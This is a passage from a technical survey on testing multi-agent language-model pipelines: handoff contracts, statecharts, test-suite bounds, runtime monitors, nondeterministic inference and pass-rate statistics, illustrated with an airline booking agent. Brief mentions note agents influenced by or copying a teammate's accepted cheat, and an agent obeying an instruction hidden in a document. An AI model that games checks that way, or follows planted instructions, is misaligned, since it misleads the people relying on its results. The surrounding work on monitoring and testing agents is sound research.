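Such a contract never rejects a good handoff, and each new rule can only reduce the number of bad ones that pass. Simple rules would exclude several of the faults that Wang et al. and Shekkizhar et al. found in agent runs, including placeholder arguments, work submitted before a colleague's reply, and purchases above a stated price ceiling. A plausible invented fact could still pass, because it can have the right type and arrive at the right time.

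The argument fails if a rule is too strict. A passenger might accept a fee "as long as it's no more than my wife paid", which triage can't enter as an amount. A contract that requires a number would reject an accurate handoff or, with constrained decoding, lead the model to invent a limit. The developer can add a free-text field for other conditions, but the contract then does little to constrain what that field contains.

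## Finite state models of agents whose state is a text

Free text is a problem for the statechart as well as the contract. In a statechart, what a component does next depends only on its current state and the next event. The Timer in the alternating bit protocol, for example, has three states, and nothing else about its past matters. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the program has to put everything relevant back into the prompt. An agent's state is therefore everything in the prompt, which is called its context. Even with 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{5000}$ possible contexts. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to draw, so a statechart of an agent has to treat huge numbers of different contexts as the same state.

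### Message classes

The grouping starts with an abstraction function, a rule that assigns each concrete message to one of a finite set of classes. If $M$ is the set of messages and $\Sigma$ the set of classes, it is a function $\alpha: M\to\Sigma$. The classes serve as the events of the statechart. With initial state $s_0$ and transition function $\delta$, the messages $m_1,\ldots,m_t$ lead to the state

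$$\delta(\cdots\delta(\delta(s_0,\alpha(m_1)),\alpha(m_2))\cdots,\alpha(m_t)).$$

Two conversations with the same sequence of classes always end in the same state, however much their wording differs.

Suppose an engineer models the airline's booking agent with four states: no confirmation number, number given, seat chosen and seat changed. Passengers' messages fall into five classes: giving a number, naming a seat, agreeing, asking a question and cancelling.

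For tool calls, a few lines of code can serve as the abstraction function. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) use the name of the called function if there is one, and otherwise look for action tags and commands. If no rule matches, they use the sender's role and the type of content as the label. These rules work for a call to `update_seat`, but they can't distinguish a passenger who agrees from one who cancels.

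Sorting prose by meaning usually requires another language model. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) also uses a model to create the categories. The model reads many runs of an agent, proposes categories for the agent's actions and their results, merges those that mean the same thing, and labels every step of every run. Creating the categories requires a powerful model, but smaller ones can do the labelling.

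Such an abstraction function can also make mistakes. If it classifies "my wife is in 14C" as naming a seat, the statechart moves to "seat chosen" although the passenger has not chosen a seat.

### When one message can stand for its class

A test sends one concrete message, but the test obligation concerns the whole class. The step from one to the other is the uniformity hypothesis, which Bernot, Gaudel and Marre introduced for testing programs against formal specifications. Gaudel and Le Gall (2008), in *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications*, state it for a set of all possible tests divided into subsets $U_1,\ldots,U_p$:

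$$\text{for every } i \text{ and every } \tau\in U_i:\quad \text{the program passes } \tau \;\Rightarrow\; \text{it passes all of } U_i.$$

They warn that such hypotheses are often too strong, and they weaken them by splitting the subsets. Their example is a function that checks whether a container holds a given number. One rule in its specification covers the case where the number is not the last one added, so the function must search the rest. A single test could represent that case. Replacing the search with its definition splits the case into three: the rest is empty, its top element is the number, or its top element is something else. In their experience, one or two rounds of splitting give what test engineers consider good coverage and very good detection of faults.

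The splits work because they follow the structure of the specification, which the program's structure is likely to resemble. Prose has no comparable structure to guide the splits. A tester can separate "14C, please" from "the seat beside 14C" because the two requests need different handling, but a language model may also respond differently to two wordings that mean the same thing. Gaudel and Le Gall also assume that the program is deterministic and that its results don't depend on a hidden internal state. An agent that samples its output can violate the assumption of determinism by responding differently to identical messages.

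*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gives evidence of how far current models are from uniform. Its benchmark has 544 easy questions in 136 families of four closely related variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models each answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. To pass a family, a model had to answer all four variants correctly in four attempts at each, and the same five models passed 85.8% of families on average.

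They were able to answer every variant, because in every family they answered each one correctly at least once in four attempts. So in about one family in seven, a correct answer to one variant did not guarantee correct answers to the others, or even to the same question asked again. The benchmark's score combines these two kinds of inconsistency, but only differences between variants are relevant to how the tester has defined the classes.

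The errors were not spread evenly either. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors independently, it would pass only

$$0.97^{16}\approx 61\%$$

of families. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster in certain questions or families. For most classes a single test may therefore be nearly enough, while a few need many, and a tester doesn't know in advance which ones.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for text messages. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, although only 79 of the 136 families include images (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). On the other hand, all the questions are single-turn, and an agent in a long conversation has many more ways to treat two similar messages differently.

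### What a finite test suite can guarantee

Even if every class were uniform, the agent could have states that are missing from the statechart. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978 showed how to detect every deviation from a state machine in spite of such states, provided that there aren't too many. Their technique is known as the W-method. In the notation of *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024), the test suite is

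$$T=P\cdot I^{\le k+1}\cdot W.$$

For each state of the specification, $P$ contains a sequence of events that leads to it. $I^{\le k+1}$ contains every sequence of up to $k+1$ events. For any two states, $W$ contains a sequence whose outputs differ between them. Each test therefore brings the system to a state, applies some events and checks which state they led to.

Suppose the specification has $n$ states, no two equivalent, and defines a response to every event in each state. By the theorem, if the implementation is a deterministic state machine with at most $n+k$ states and passes every test in $T$, it responds correctly to every sequence of events, however long. This guarantee is much stronger than that of any coverage criterion, because it rules out every fault that a sequence of these events could reveal.

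The price is the number of tests. For $p$ events, an upper bound is

$$(1+np)\,(n-1)\,(1+p+\cdots+p^k).$$

The booking agent has $n=4$ states and $p=5$ events. Appending each of the five events to each of the four sequences in $P$ gives 20 sequences, and the empty sequence makes 21. At most $n-1=3$ sequences are needed to tell four states apart, so $21\times3=63$ tests are enough if the implementation has no extra states. With three extra states, up to three more events can come before the final check. That gives $1+5+25+125=156$ possibilities and $63\times156=9{,}828$ tests.

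| Extra states allowed | Upper bound on tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63 |
| 1 | 378 |
| 2 | 1,953 |
| 3 | 9,828 |
| 10 | 769,042,953 |

*Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021) gives a simpler, slightly looser bound of $n^2p^{k+1}$, which is 80 tests for no extra states and 10,000 for three. It also notes that a newer technique, the H-method, usually needs significantly fewer tests. But the number of tests still grows exponentially with the number of extra states, which *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes as a measure of uncertainty about the system under test.

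For an agent, that uncertainty is very large. In Vaid's experiments, seeing an accepted cheat still affected agents on a later problem. Their record was empty again by then, so a statechart would naturally put them in the same state as agents that had never seen the cheat. An agent may have any number of such hidden states. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) calls the bound on the number of states hard to estimate in practice even for conventional systems.

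A larger test suite doesn't solve this, because every finite suite stops being complete once the faulty machines it must catch can reach a certain size. *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) proves this and shows how to calculate the size. If $\ell$ is the length of the shortest test that isn't the beginning of a longer one, then some faulty machine with $(\ell+1)n$ states passes the entire suite. For example, if every test of the booking agent runs for ten events, some faulty machine with $11\times4=44$ states passes them all.

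Testers can also limit where the extra states are instead of their number. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) uses a class of faulty machines in which every state lies within $k$ events of a chosen set of sequences. This allows many more states, but a misunderstanding that develops slowly over a long conversation could still be more than $k$ events away.

### Writing the state machine in code

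A developer can avoid guessing the number of states by writing the state machine in ordinary code. The program keeps the current state in a variable and calls the language model only for work within that state. The statechart then describes the control flow correctly by construction.

*StateFlow* (2024) was an early version of this idea. Its transition function has the form

$$\delta: S\times\Gamma^*\to S,$$

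where $S$ is the set of states and $\Gamma^*$ the set of possible context histories. A fixed rule can choose the next state, or a language model can. *SHERPA* (2025) adds nested states and offers the same choice. If a model chooses, the code can still limit it to the transitions that leave the current state, but which one it takes depends on the whole context again.

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues against letting a model choose the next step. Loops, branches and stopping conditions have to run exactly as specified, and a model that samples each step from a probability distribution can't guarantee that, however capable it is. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) puts the whole workflow in source code and calls the model only at fixed points. *Concordat* (2026) leaves the agent more freedom. Developers write a finite-state protocol over named actions, and the program restricts the agent to the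 tools that the current state permits.

Some component still has to turn a passenger's message into an event. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a language model goes through a workflow graph after each turn. For every node, it quotes the criterion, cites evidence and decides whether the conversation satisfies the criterion. Code stores the resulting state, so the agent can't lose track of it, but the state is wrong if the model's decision is wrong.

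This division makes testing easier because the tester can check the two parts separately. The booking controller has four states in its code, so the tester can check it completely with at most 63 tests by feeding it event names directly. The uniformity hypothesis now applies to the message classifier, which the tester can run on thousands of labelled examples without running the whole pipeline.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compares agents that only see the state of a task with agents whose bookings pass through a gate in code. The gate eliminated repeated bookings and bookings that a later request had replaced. It also stopped premature bookings, to the extent that the compiled rules were accurate. The remaining faults were steps the agent left out, legitimate repeats it refused, and bookings that the state allowed but nobody had requested. A gate can't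 supply a missing action, and it can't enforce a condition that the state doesn't represent. For example, if the state can't represent "only if it costs nothing", the gate will allow the agent to book a $30 seat.

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites StateFlow as showing that structured workflows outperform unstructured prompting on multi-step tasks. But such gains are hard to attribute to the state machine alone. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026) points out that existing systems don't isolate the effect of what controls execution.

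Coded controllers must also handle people who depart from the script. In *Bellman Language Models* (2026), a controller for telephone support sends every message itself when the state determines what to send. An earlier version took about 66 microseconds per step. When a customer says something that the rules can't interpret, the program either passes the turn to a language model or sends a fixed request to describe what is on the phone's screen. The fixed request keeps the statechart accurate, but a customer with an unusual problem may not get help. A language model may help that customer, but the statechart then no longer determines the reply.

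*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* raises the more general objection that developers fix the states before the run, so the agent can't add one when it meets a situation they didn't foresee. *SHERPA* stores its state machine as data, which a program can change. But earlier tests won't have covered any state added during a run.

### Checking runs against the statechart

A developer who wants to leave control with the agent can use a monitor to compare each run with the statechart. The monitor checks only behavior that occurs, so it needs no bound on the number of hidden states, but it also provides no assurance about future runs.

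*Soteria* (2026) describes the procedure for a single tool call:

1. Add the proposed call to a copy of the trace, without a result.
2. Check all rules about what must never happen, and block the call if it would break one.
3. Run the tool, add the result to the trace, and check the rules that depend on results.
4. When the task ends, check the rules about what must happen eventually.

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) used similar rules to measure how well seven models follow procedures. The tasks came from 12 templates with loops, branches and lists, and required 2 to 50 tool calls. The tools only did arithmetic, so a program could calculate the correct trace and answer. They measured compliance as the weighted share of rules that a run satisfied.

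Each model completed 360 runs in each of three settings. In the first, the program only scored the finished run. In the second, it blocked a call that broke a rule and issued a warning, but let the same call through if the agent repeated it. In the third, it ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Order checks passed, first setting | Correct answers, first setting | Compliance, scoring only | Compliance, block and warn | Compliance, end the run |
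|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62% | 99% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 69% | 43% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45% | 83% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29% | 51% | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15% | 94% | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 11% | 33% | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12% | 56% | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 |

Every model was weakest at ordering its tool calls. The models mostly chose the right tools and called them the right number of times, but they skipped steps or made calls together that should have come one after another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still gave the correct answer in 94% of runs. The wrong order may be harmless in arithmetic, but an agent that charges a passenger before asking for consent has done something wrong even if the passenger would have agreed, and a tester who checks only final answers would miss it.

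Blocking with a warning improved compliance for five models and slightly reduced it for two. It raised the share of correct answers by only about two percentage points on average. Ending the run was riskier, since three models complied less than they did without enforcement. Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping halfway through a real transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state.

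Compliance then served as part of the training reward for a small, four-billion-parameter model. The model's compliance on the full benchmark rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and its accuracy rose from 13% to 57%. Training can therefore make an agent fit its statechart better, although these results come from one model and artificial tools.

On more realistic tasks, *VIGIL* (2026) monitors agents that follow "skills", which are documents with instructions for a particular kind of work. Its evaluation covered 152 labelled runs and 216 runs of skills published by companies such as NVIDIA and Anthropic. The monitor caught 95.8% of violations (recall), and 89.6% of its alarms were correct (precision). It also exposed 34 confirmed violations, one of which revealed a defect in an NVIDIA specification rather than in the agent.

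A monitor also depends on what the program records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tried formal monitoring on recorded attacks from existing benchmarks. Its central finding is that the contents of the trace matter as much as what the rule language can express. If the trace contains the seat and the price but not the passenger's limit, no rule can check the price against that limit.

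### Drafting statecharts from text

Coded controllers and monitors both need someone to write the model, and developers may want a language model to draft it. Abdulkarim, Boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Structure- and Event-Driven Frameworks for State Machine Modeling with Large Language Models*, tested this on eight exercises from a university course, including a dishwasher, a printer and a chess clock. They compared each draft with an expert's diagram using the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

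$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

| Part of the statechart | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| States | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Transitions | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Guards (conditions on transitions) | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Actions | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Parallel regions | 0.53 | 0.19 |

Both models left out more than they invented. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall precision was 0.79, but its recall was 0.64. Asking for the parts in several steps, starting from the first draft, raised GPT-4o's overall score from 0.54 to 0.66 but lowered Claude's from 0.70 to 0.63.

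Both models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The experts' diagrams are also not the only correct ones, and a single person graded each set of drafts. The pattern is still useful for deciding what to check. For example, a passenger's condition about fees would be a guard, so a draft could easily omit it. The testing tool FLARE extracts specifications from a pipeline's source code, which can be a better starting point than a description.

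### Learning the model from traces

Traces of past runs are another source. Cho and colleagues build a state machine from them in three steps:

1. Put the sequence of activities from each run into a tree, so that runs with the same beginning share a branch.
2. Merge all points in the tree that follow the same activity.
3. Remove transitions that occurred only once, unless a state has no other way out.

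The evaluation covered 12 public collections of agent runs, including programming, web browsing and customer service. The finite state machines had between 7 and 43 states and took less than a second to build. In every collection, the machine could follow at least 99.7% of the steps, on average, in runs that hadn't been used to build it. It rejected random sequences and at least 99.9% of shuffled ones.

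The small size is less remarkable than it seems. Merging by the last activity always produces one state for each activity plus an initial state, so

$$|Q|=|\mathcal A|+1,$$

where $Q$ is the set of states and $\mathcal A$ the set of activities. The abstraction function had already reduced the runs to between 6 and 42 activities. The number of states therefore reflects how the researchers labelled the messages, not how many ways of behaving the agent has.

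Such a machine's state records only the last step. It can capture that a seat change usually follows a message from the passenger, but not that the passenger must have given a confirmation number earlier. It is also relatively poor at detecting missing steps. When Cho and colleagues deleted one step from a run, the machine rejected between 61% and 98% of the altered runs, depending on the collection. It accepted the rest because the steps on either side of the gap also occur next to each other elsewhere.

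Alergia, the algorithm that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use, merges two points only if what follows them is similar, so it can keep two situations apart even when the last step was the same. In Cho and colleagues' comparison, it fitted the runs equally well but used up to six times as many states.

Whether a run fits the learned machine is almost no help in predicting whether it succeeded. Cho and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Fit alone gave an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance. The AUROC rose to as much as 0.94 when they added how often the run visited each state, the length of its messages, the number of errors and how unusual its transitions were. Failed runs mostly follow permitted transitions, and the signs of failure are in details that a plain state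 machine omits.

Their monitor for unfinished runs is less convincing. On a collection of programming tasks, it stopped runs about a third of the way through with an F1 score of 0.904, but flagging every run would have scored 0.914 because 84% of the runs failed.

A single finite state machine built from the runs of four language models could replay all the runs of each model on the same customer-service tasks. The transitions seem to depend more on the tools and the surrounding program than on the language model. A developer who switches models may therefore be able to keep the statechart and its tests, but even if the statechart could replay all of the new model's runs, that wouldn't show that the new model handles the messages equally well.

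The number of traces determines which transitions the machine can include. If every transition occurs in at least a share $p_{\min}$ of independent runs, the chance of missing any of $r$ transitions is at most $\varepsilon$ after

$$N\ge\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\ln\frac{r}{\varepsilon}$$

runs. For a machine with 51 transitions, each occurring in at least 1% of runs, 693 runs are enough to keep that chance below 5%. If the rarest handoff occurs in only one run in a thousand, the same formula requires about 6,930.

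## Repeated runs: coverage when the same input gives different results

A handoff may be rare in recorded runs because passengers seldom need it, or because the agents don't always make it when they should. If the agents are inconsistent, a tester can send the same message twice and trigger the handoff only once. Coverage from single runs then depends partly on chance, and one successful run is weak evidence that an interaction works.

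### Where the variation comes from

A language model gives each possible next token $v$ a score $\ell_v$. The program running the model turns the scores into probabilities,

$$p(v)=\frac{e^{\ell_v/T}}{\sum_w e^{\ell_w/T}},$$

and draws a token at random. The temperature $T$ controls how much the draws vary. At a low temperature, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest score, and at temperature zero the program simply takes that token.

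In a chatbot, a different token may change only the wording. In an agent it can change which tool runs. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe a support agent that receives the same customer message several times. It might ask a question in one run, check the account in another and recommend a human in a third. Each choice changes what the agent reads next, so the runs drift further apart. Sampling is only one of the sources they list, and each source needs a different remedy:

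| Source of variation | Example in the airline pipeline | What a tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | the model draws a different tool name | fix the random seed and the settings |
| Model computation | a busy server slightly changes the scores | control the hardware, software and batching, which hosted services rarely allow |
| Context | the prompt contains a different version of the fee policy | save and reuse the exact prompt |
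| Surrounding program | a timeout triggers a second attempt | fix the program's version and timing |
| Tools and outside world | someone else has taken seat 4C | replay recorded results |

Temperature zero removes the first source but not the second. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a computer evaluates $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ as 0 but $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains that a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same batch always gives the same result, but users can't control how many other requests are batched with theirs.

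The lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With code that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 were identical throughout. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version of this code took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the serving program SGLang now has a deterministic mode based on the lab's work.

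In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small Qwen2.5 model on the same texts both one at a time and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 changes occurred where the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of steps.

Such small rates add up over a long answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of answers differed in at least one token between the two conditions. Training the model to separate its two highest scores reduced this to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The trained models were all small, so the percentages may not apply to the models that run commercial agents.

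A few identical runs are poor evidence that an agent will behave the same way on a busy server, because whether results vary can depend on text length and batch size. With texts of 512 tokens, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no difference in the gap between the top two scores at any batch size they tried. With 384 tokens, the gap changed at more than half the steps in batches of 8 and 16, but at none in batches of 32. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for one prompt to a larger model. The answer changed in a batch of 8 identical prompts but not in batches of 32 or 128.

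Deterministic serving is still useful because it lets a developer reproduce a failure exactly while looking for its cause. But it guarantees the same answer only when the prompt is identical, and a slight change in wording can change the answer.

### Conformance when several outputs are allowed

Testers faced nondeterminism long before language models, for example in protocols where either of two messages may arrive first. The Siemens method's single-path tests can report false failures in such cases. Under ioco, the conformance relation that Jan Tretmans introduced in the 1990s, a test is a tree. The tester follows the branch that matches each output, and the test fails only if the specification doesn't allow that output.

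If $\mathrm{out}_X(\sigma)$ is the set of outputs, including silence, that system $X$ can produce after the sequence of events $\sigma$, an implementation $I$ conforms to a specification $S$ when

$$\mathrm{out}_I(\sigma)\subseteq \mathrm{out}_S(\sigma)\quad\text{for every sequence }\sigma\text{ that } S \text{ allows}.$$

The theory requires the implementation to accept every input in every state. Language models meet this requirement better than most software, since they respond to almost any text.

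The harder requirement is fairness, the assumption that an implementation will eventually show everything it can do if testers repeat a test often enough. They need this assumption because a faulty output may appear in only some runs. Testers can't work out from this assumption how many runs they need. It can also be false, because an agent tested at temperature zero on an idle server may never show what it does on a busy one.

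Sampling causes the opposite problem, because the formula for $p(v)$ gives every token a probability above zero. Without further restrictions, an agent could produce any tool call it has access to, however unlikely. Under ioco, an agent that makes a forbidden call once in a billion runs fails to conform, just like one that makes it every day. Code can prevent the call by withholding the tool. No code can rule out every misleading sentence, so for prose it is more useful to ask how often a fault occurs.

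*Ioco Theory for Probabilistic Automata* (Gerhold and Stoelinga, 2015) extends ioco to specifications that include probabilities. Its relation, pioco, requires the implementation to produce each sequence of events with a probability that the specification can match. If the specification leaves a choice open, the implementation may make that choice in any way.

Suppose the shuffle function of a music player must choose between two songs with equal probability. A player that always chooses the first song satisfies ioco, because the specification allows that song every time. It violates pioco. To check the probabilities, a tester runs the player many times and compares the observed count $O_i$ of each outcome with the expected count $E_i$:

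$$\chi^2=\sum_i\frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i}.$$

If the player chooses the first song 64 times out of 100, then $\chi^2=14^2/50+14^2/50=7.84$. A correct player's $\chi^2$ would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the tester would reject this player.

An agent pipeline has no such probabilities to compare with. If a developer specified that triage should send 97% of seat requests to the booking agent, a triage agent that correctly sent all of them there would violate the specification. A minimum frequency is more sensible than an exact one. The statistics also assume that every run comes from the same distribution, which is false if the provider updates the model during the tests.

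### How many clean runs rule out a fault

If a fault occurs independently in a share $p$ of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

To make this chance at least 95%, the tester needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

The airline pipeline has 13 test obligations. If the tester runs a separate series of tests for each one, the totals are:

| Fault rate | Clean runs for one obligation | Clean runs for 13 obligations |
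|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 377 |
| 5% | 59 | 767 |
| 1% | 299 | 3,887 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 38,935 |

An agent with a fault rate of 1% or more would produce 299 clean runs less than 5% of the time, so 299 clean runs exclude such a rate with 95% confidence. This confidence applies to each obligation separately. If all 13 obligations had a 1% fault, 299 runs of each would have only about a $0.95^{13}\approx51\%$ chance of revealing every fault. Keeping the chance of missing any of them below 5% takes 551 runs per obligation, or 7,163 in total.

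The tester may need fewer runs if obligations are combined, since one long conversation can use all four handoffs and both tools. But even many runs may be no more informative than one, because 299 runs of the same message on an idle server at temperature zero may all produce the same trace.

Even with sampling, repeating one message tests only that message. Suppose the booking agent always mishandles the same 1% of seat requests and handles the rest correctly. A tester who repeats one randomly chosen request has a 99% chance of missing the fault, however many runs there are. With 299 requests drawn at random from real use, the chance of missing it is below 5%. It is therefore usually better to spend runs on different messages, although repeating a message that has failed once helps to measure how often it fails.

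Repetition can also make coverage misleading. If a run meets obligation $\omega$ with probability $q_\omega$, the expected coverage after $n$ runs is

$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{\omega\in O}\bigl(1-(1-q_\omega)^n\bigr),$$

which approaches 100% as long as every $q_\omega$ is above zero. If triage makes a required handoff in only 10% of runs, 29 runs still have a 95% chance of covering it. The report would then count the handoff as covered, although triage fails to make it nine times out of ten. A count of how often each obligation occurred would reveal the fault.

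### Transitions late in a conversation

A fault in a late transition can appear only if the run gets that far. If each earlier step follows the planned path with probability $q_i$ given that the previous steps did, the chance of reaching the transition is

$$r=q_1q_2\cdots q_k.$$

A fault that affects a share $p$ of the runs that reach the transition then appears in only $rp$ of all runs. With handoffs that go as planned 90% of the time and a 1% fault at the end, the numbers are:

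| Handoffs before the transition | Chance of reaching it | Runs for a 95% chance of reaching it once | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2 | 332 |
| 5 | 59% | 4 | 506 |
| 10 | 35% | 7 | 858 |
| 20 | 12% | 24 | 2,463 |

Covering the most distant transition takes 24 runs, while finding its fault takes about a hundred times as many. The gap is smaller for more frequent faults, but a tester who stops as soon as coverage reaches 100% has usually run each late transition only a few times.

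These calculations treat every departure from the path as a lost run, which is too pessimistic if agents can recover and return to the path. The calculations can also be too optimistic, because runs that go smoothly for ten handoffs may be the easy ones, and the fault may mostly affect harder runs that don't get that far.

### Verdicts based on pass rates

Most developers can't afford to rule out every 1% fault after every change. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15. At those prices, 3,887 runs would cost about $19,000 to $58,000. The AgentAssay testing library instead checks whether an agent's pass rate is above a chosen threshold or has fallen since the last version.

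It gives one of three verdicts. If $k$ of $n$ runs pass, the library calculates the Wilson interval, a range of plausible values for the true pass rate:

$$\frac{k+z^2/2\;\pm\; z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n+z^2/4}}{n+z^2},\qquad z=1.96\text{ for 95\% confidence}.$$

The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. With a threshold of 85%, an agent that passes 45 of 50 runs gets an interval of about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. At the same pass rate, 100 runs are still too few, but with 200 runs the lower end just exceeds 85% and the agent passes. Even an agent that never fails needs 381 runs to pass at a threshold of 99%.

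To save runs, AgentAssay can use a sequential test, which checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. Suppose a pass rate of 90% is acceptable and 80% is not. The score starts at zero and changes after each run by

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9}\approx-0.118\ \text{ for a pass},\qquad \ln\frac{0.2}{0.1}\approx0.693\ \text{ for a failure}.$$

With error limits of 5% for rejecting an acceptable agent and 10% for accepting an unacceptable one, the agent passes when the score falls to $-2.25$ and fails when it rises to 2.89. Twenty passing runs in a row or five failing runs in a row are enough to stop testing.

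In Bhardwaj's experiments, the sequential test stopped after an average of 22 runs instead of a fixed 100, which cut costs by 78%. However, every run in the comparison passed, so there was no fall in the pass rate to detect. Passing 22 runs also establishes less than the formula for clean runs requires. A fault that occurs in 5% of runs would be missed about 32% of the time, and one that occurs in 1% of runs would be missed about 80% of the time.

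A second technique summarises each trace as a list of numbers, such as how often each tool ran, the number of steps, the length of the answer and the number of errors. A statistical test compares these "fingerprints" between versions. Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected 86% of behavioral changes while pass rates detected none, but the pass rate never changed, so it could not have detected anything. A changed fingerprint isn't necessarily a fault, because the agent may only have become wordier. Fingerprints can also miss faults, because the tools and the number of steps can stay the same when triage drops the condition "only if it costs nothing". Experiments with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation.

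The largest reported saving, 100%, comes from analysing stored traces without running the agent. This works for checking old runs against a new contract or measuring their coverage. But as Bhardwaj notes, comparing them with a new version of the agent requires running that version.

AgentAssay also measures coverage in five ways:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Tools | share of available tools that the agent called |
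| Paths | distinct sequences of actions and tools, as a share of an estimated total |
| States | distinct states after grouping, converted to a score below 100% |
| Boundaries | share of extreme argument values that the tests tried |
| Models | share of the intended language models that the tester tried |

Nobody knows how many paths an agent can take, so the library borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If the runs contain $d$ distinct paths, of which $f_1$ occurred once and $f_2$ occurred twice, the estimated total is

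$$d+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

If runs have produced 20 distinct paths, eight seen once and four seen twice, the estimated total is 28 and coverage is 71%. If the next run takes a new path, the estimate rises to about 31 and coverage falls to 67%. The fall is reasonable, since a new path suggests that others remain unseen, but it means coverage isn't a share of a fixed list of obligations. None of the five measures lists handoffs separately. In OpenAI's library, where a handoff appears to the model as a tool, the tool measure could include handoffs, but it wouldn't record which state the receiving agent was in.

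### Fixing the model's replies

A tester can avoid most of the randomness by replacing the language model with a mock. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how BMW and Amazon Web Services do this. In their method, the program records a trace of every model call and tool call, a mock can supply replies written in advance, and assertions compare the trace with what should have happened.

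In one test of an assistant for drivers, a customer gives a new phone number, and the test checks that the agent looked up the customer and then called the update tool with the right customer identifier and number. The test doesn't check the wording of the agent's reply, so the tester can translate the customer's message into German or Chinese and run the same test.

Mocks can also help a test reach late transitions. In another test, the mock supplies the agent's first two turns, which greet the driver and check the vehicle. The real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tires next Monday, and the test asserts that it books a particular tire appointment. Because the earlier turns are fixed, every run reaches the booking, so $r=1$.

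To test an agent that investigates failures in cloud services, the testers mock its tools. The mocked tools return the symptoms of a failure with a known cause, such as a deleted network rule, and the test checks whether the agent finds that cause. Another test checks that the agent reads the system's architecture before the error logs, because many services produce similar error messages.

Kohl and colleagues report faster debugging and tests that are easier to reuse, but their evaluation is qualitative, and they call for a large study comparing development with and without such tests. The driver assistant's tests covered 96% of the Python code around the model, but that code only partly determines the agent's behavior.

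If all the models and tools are mocks, a test gives the same result every time and one run is enough. It can find conventional faults in the program, such as a handoff that doesn't set the flight number or a tool that expects a different field name. But as Kohl and colleagues warn, mocking every interacting component gives no real insight into how they work together. What the test can reveal about a handoff depends on which agents use a real model:

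| Sending agent | Receiving agent | Faults the test can reveal | Faults it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| mock | mock | errors in the code between them | any misunderstanding by a model |
| mock | real | mishandling of the message the tester wrote | mishandling of messages the tester didn't think of |
| real | mock | omissions, invented facts, wrong routing | what the receiver would do with the message |
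| real | real | all of these, if they occur during the test | faults too rare to appear in the available runs |

A mocked agent gives only the replies its tester expects, so it can't drop a passenger's condition, forget to call a tool, copy a teammate's cheat or obey an instruction hidden in a document. Wild's finance system had the same problem when the gateway's mock accepted identifiers that the real account service couldn't read.

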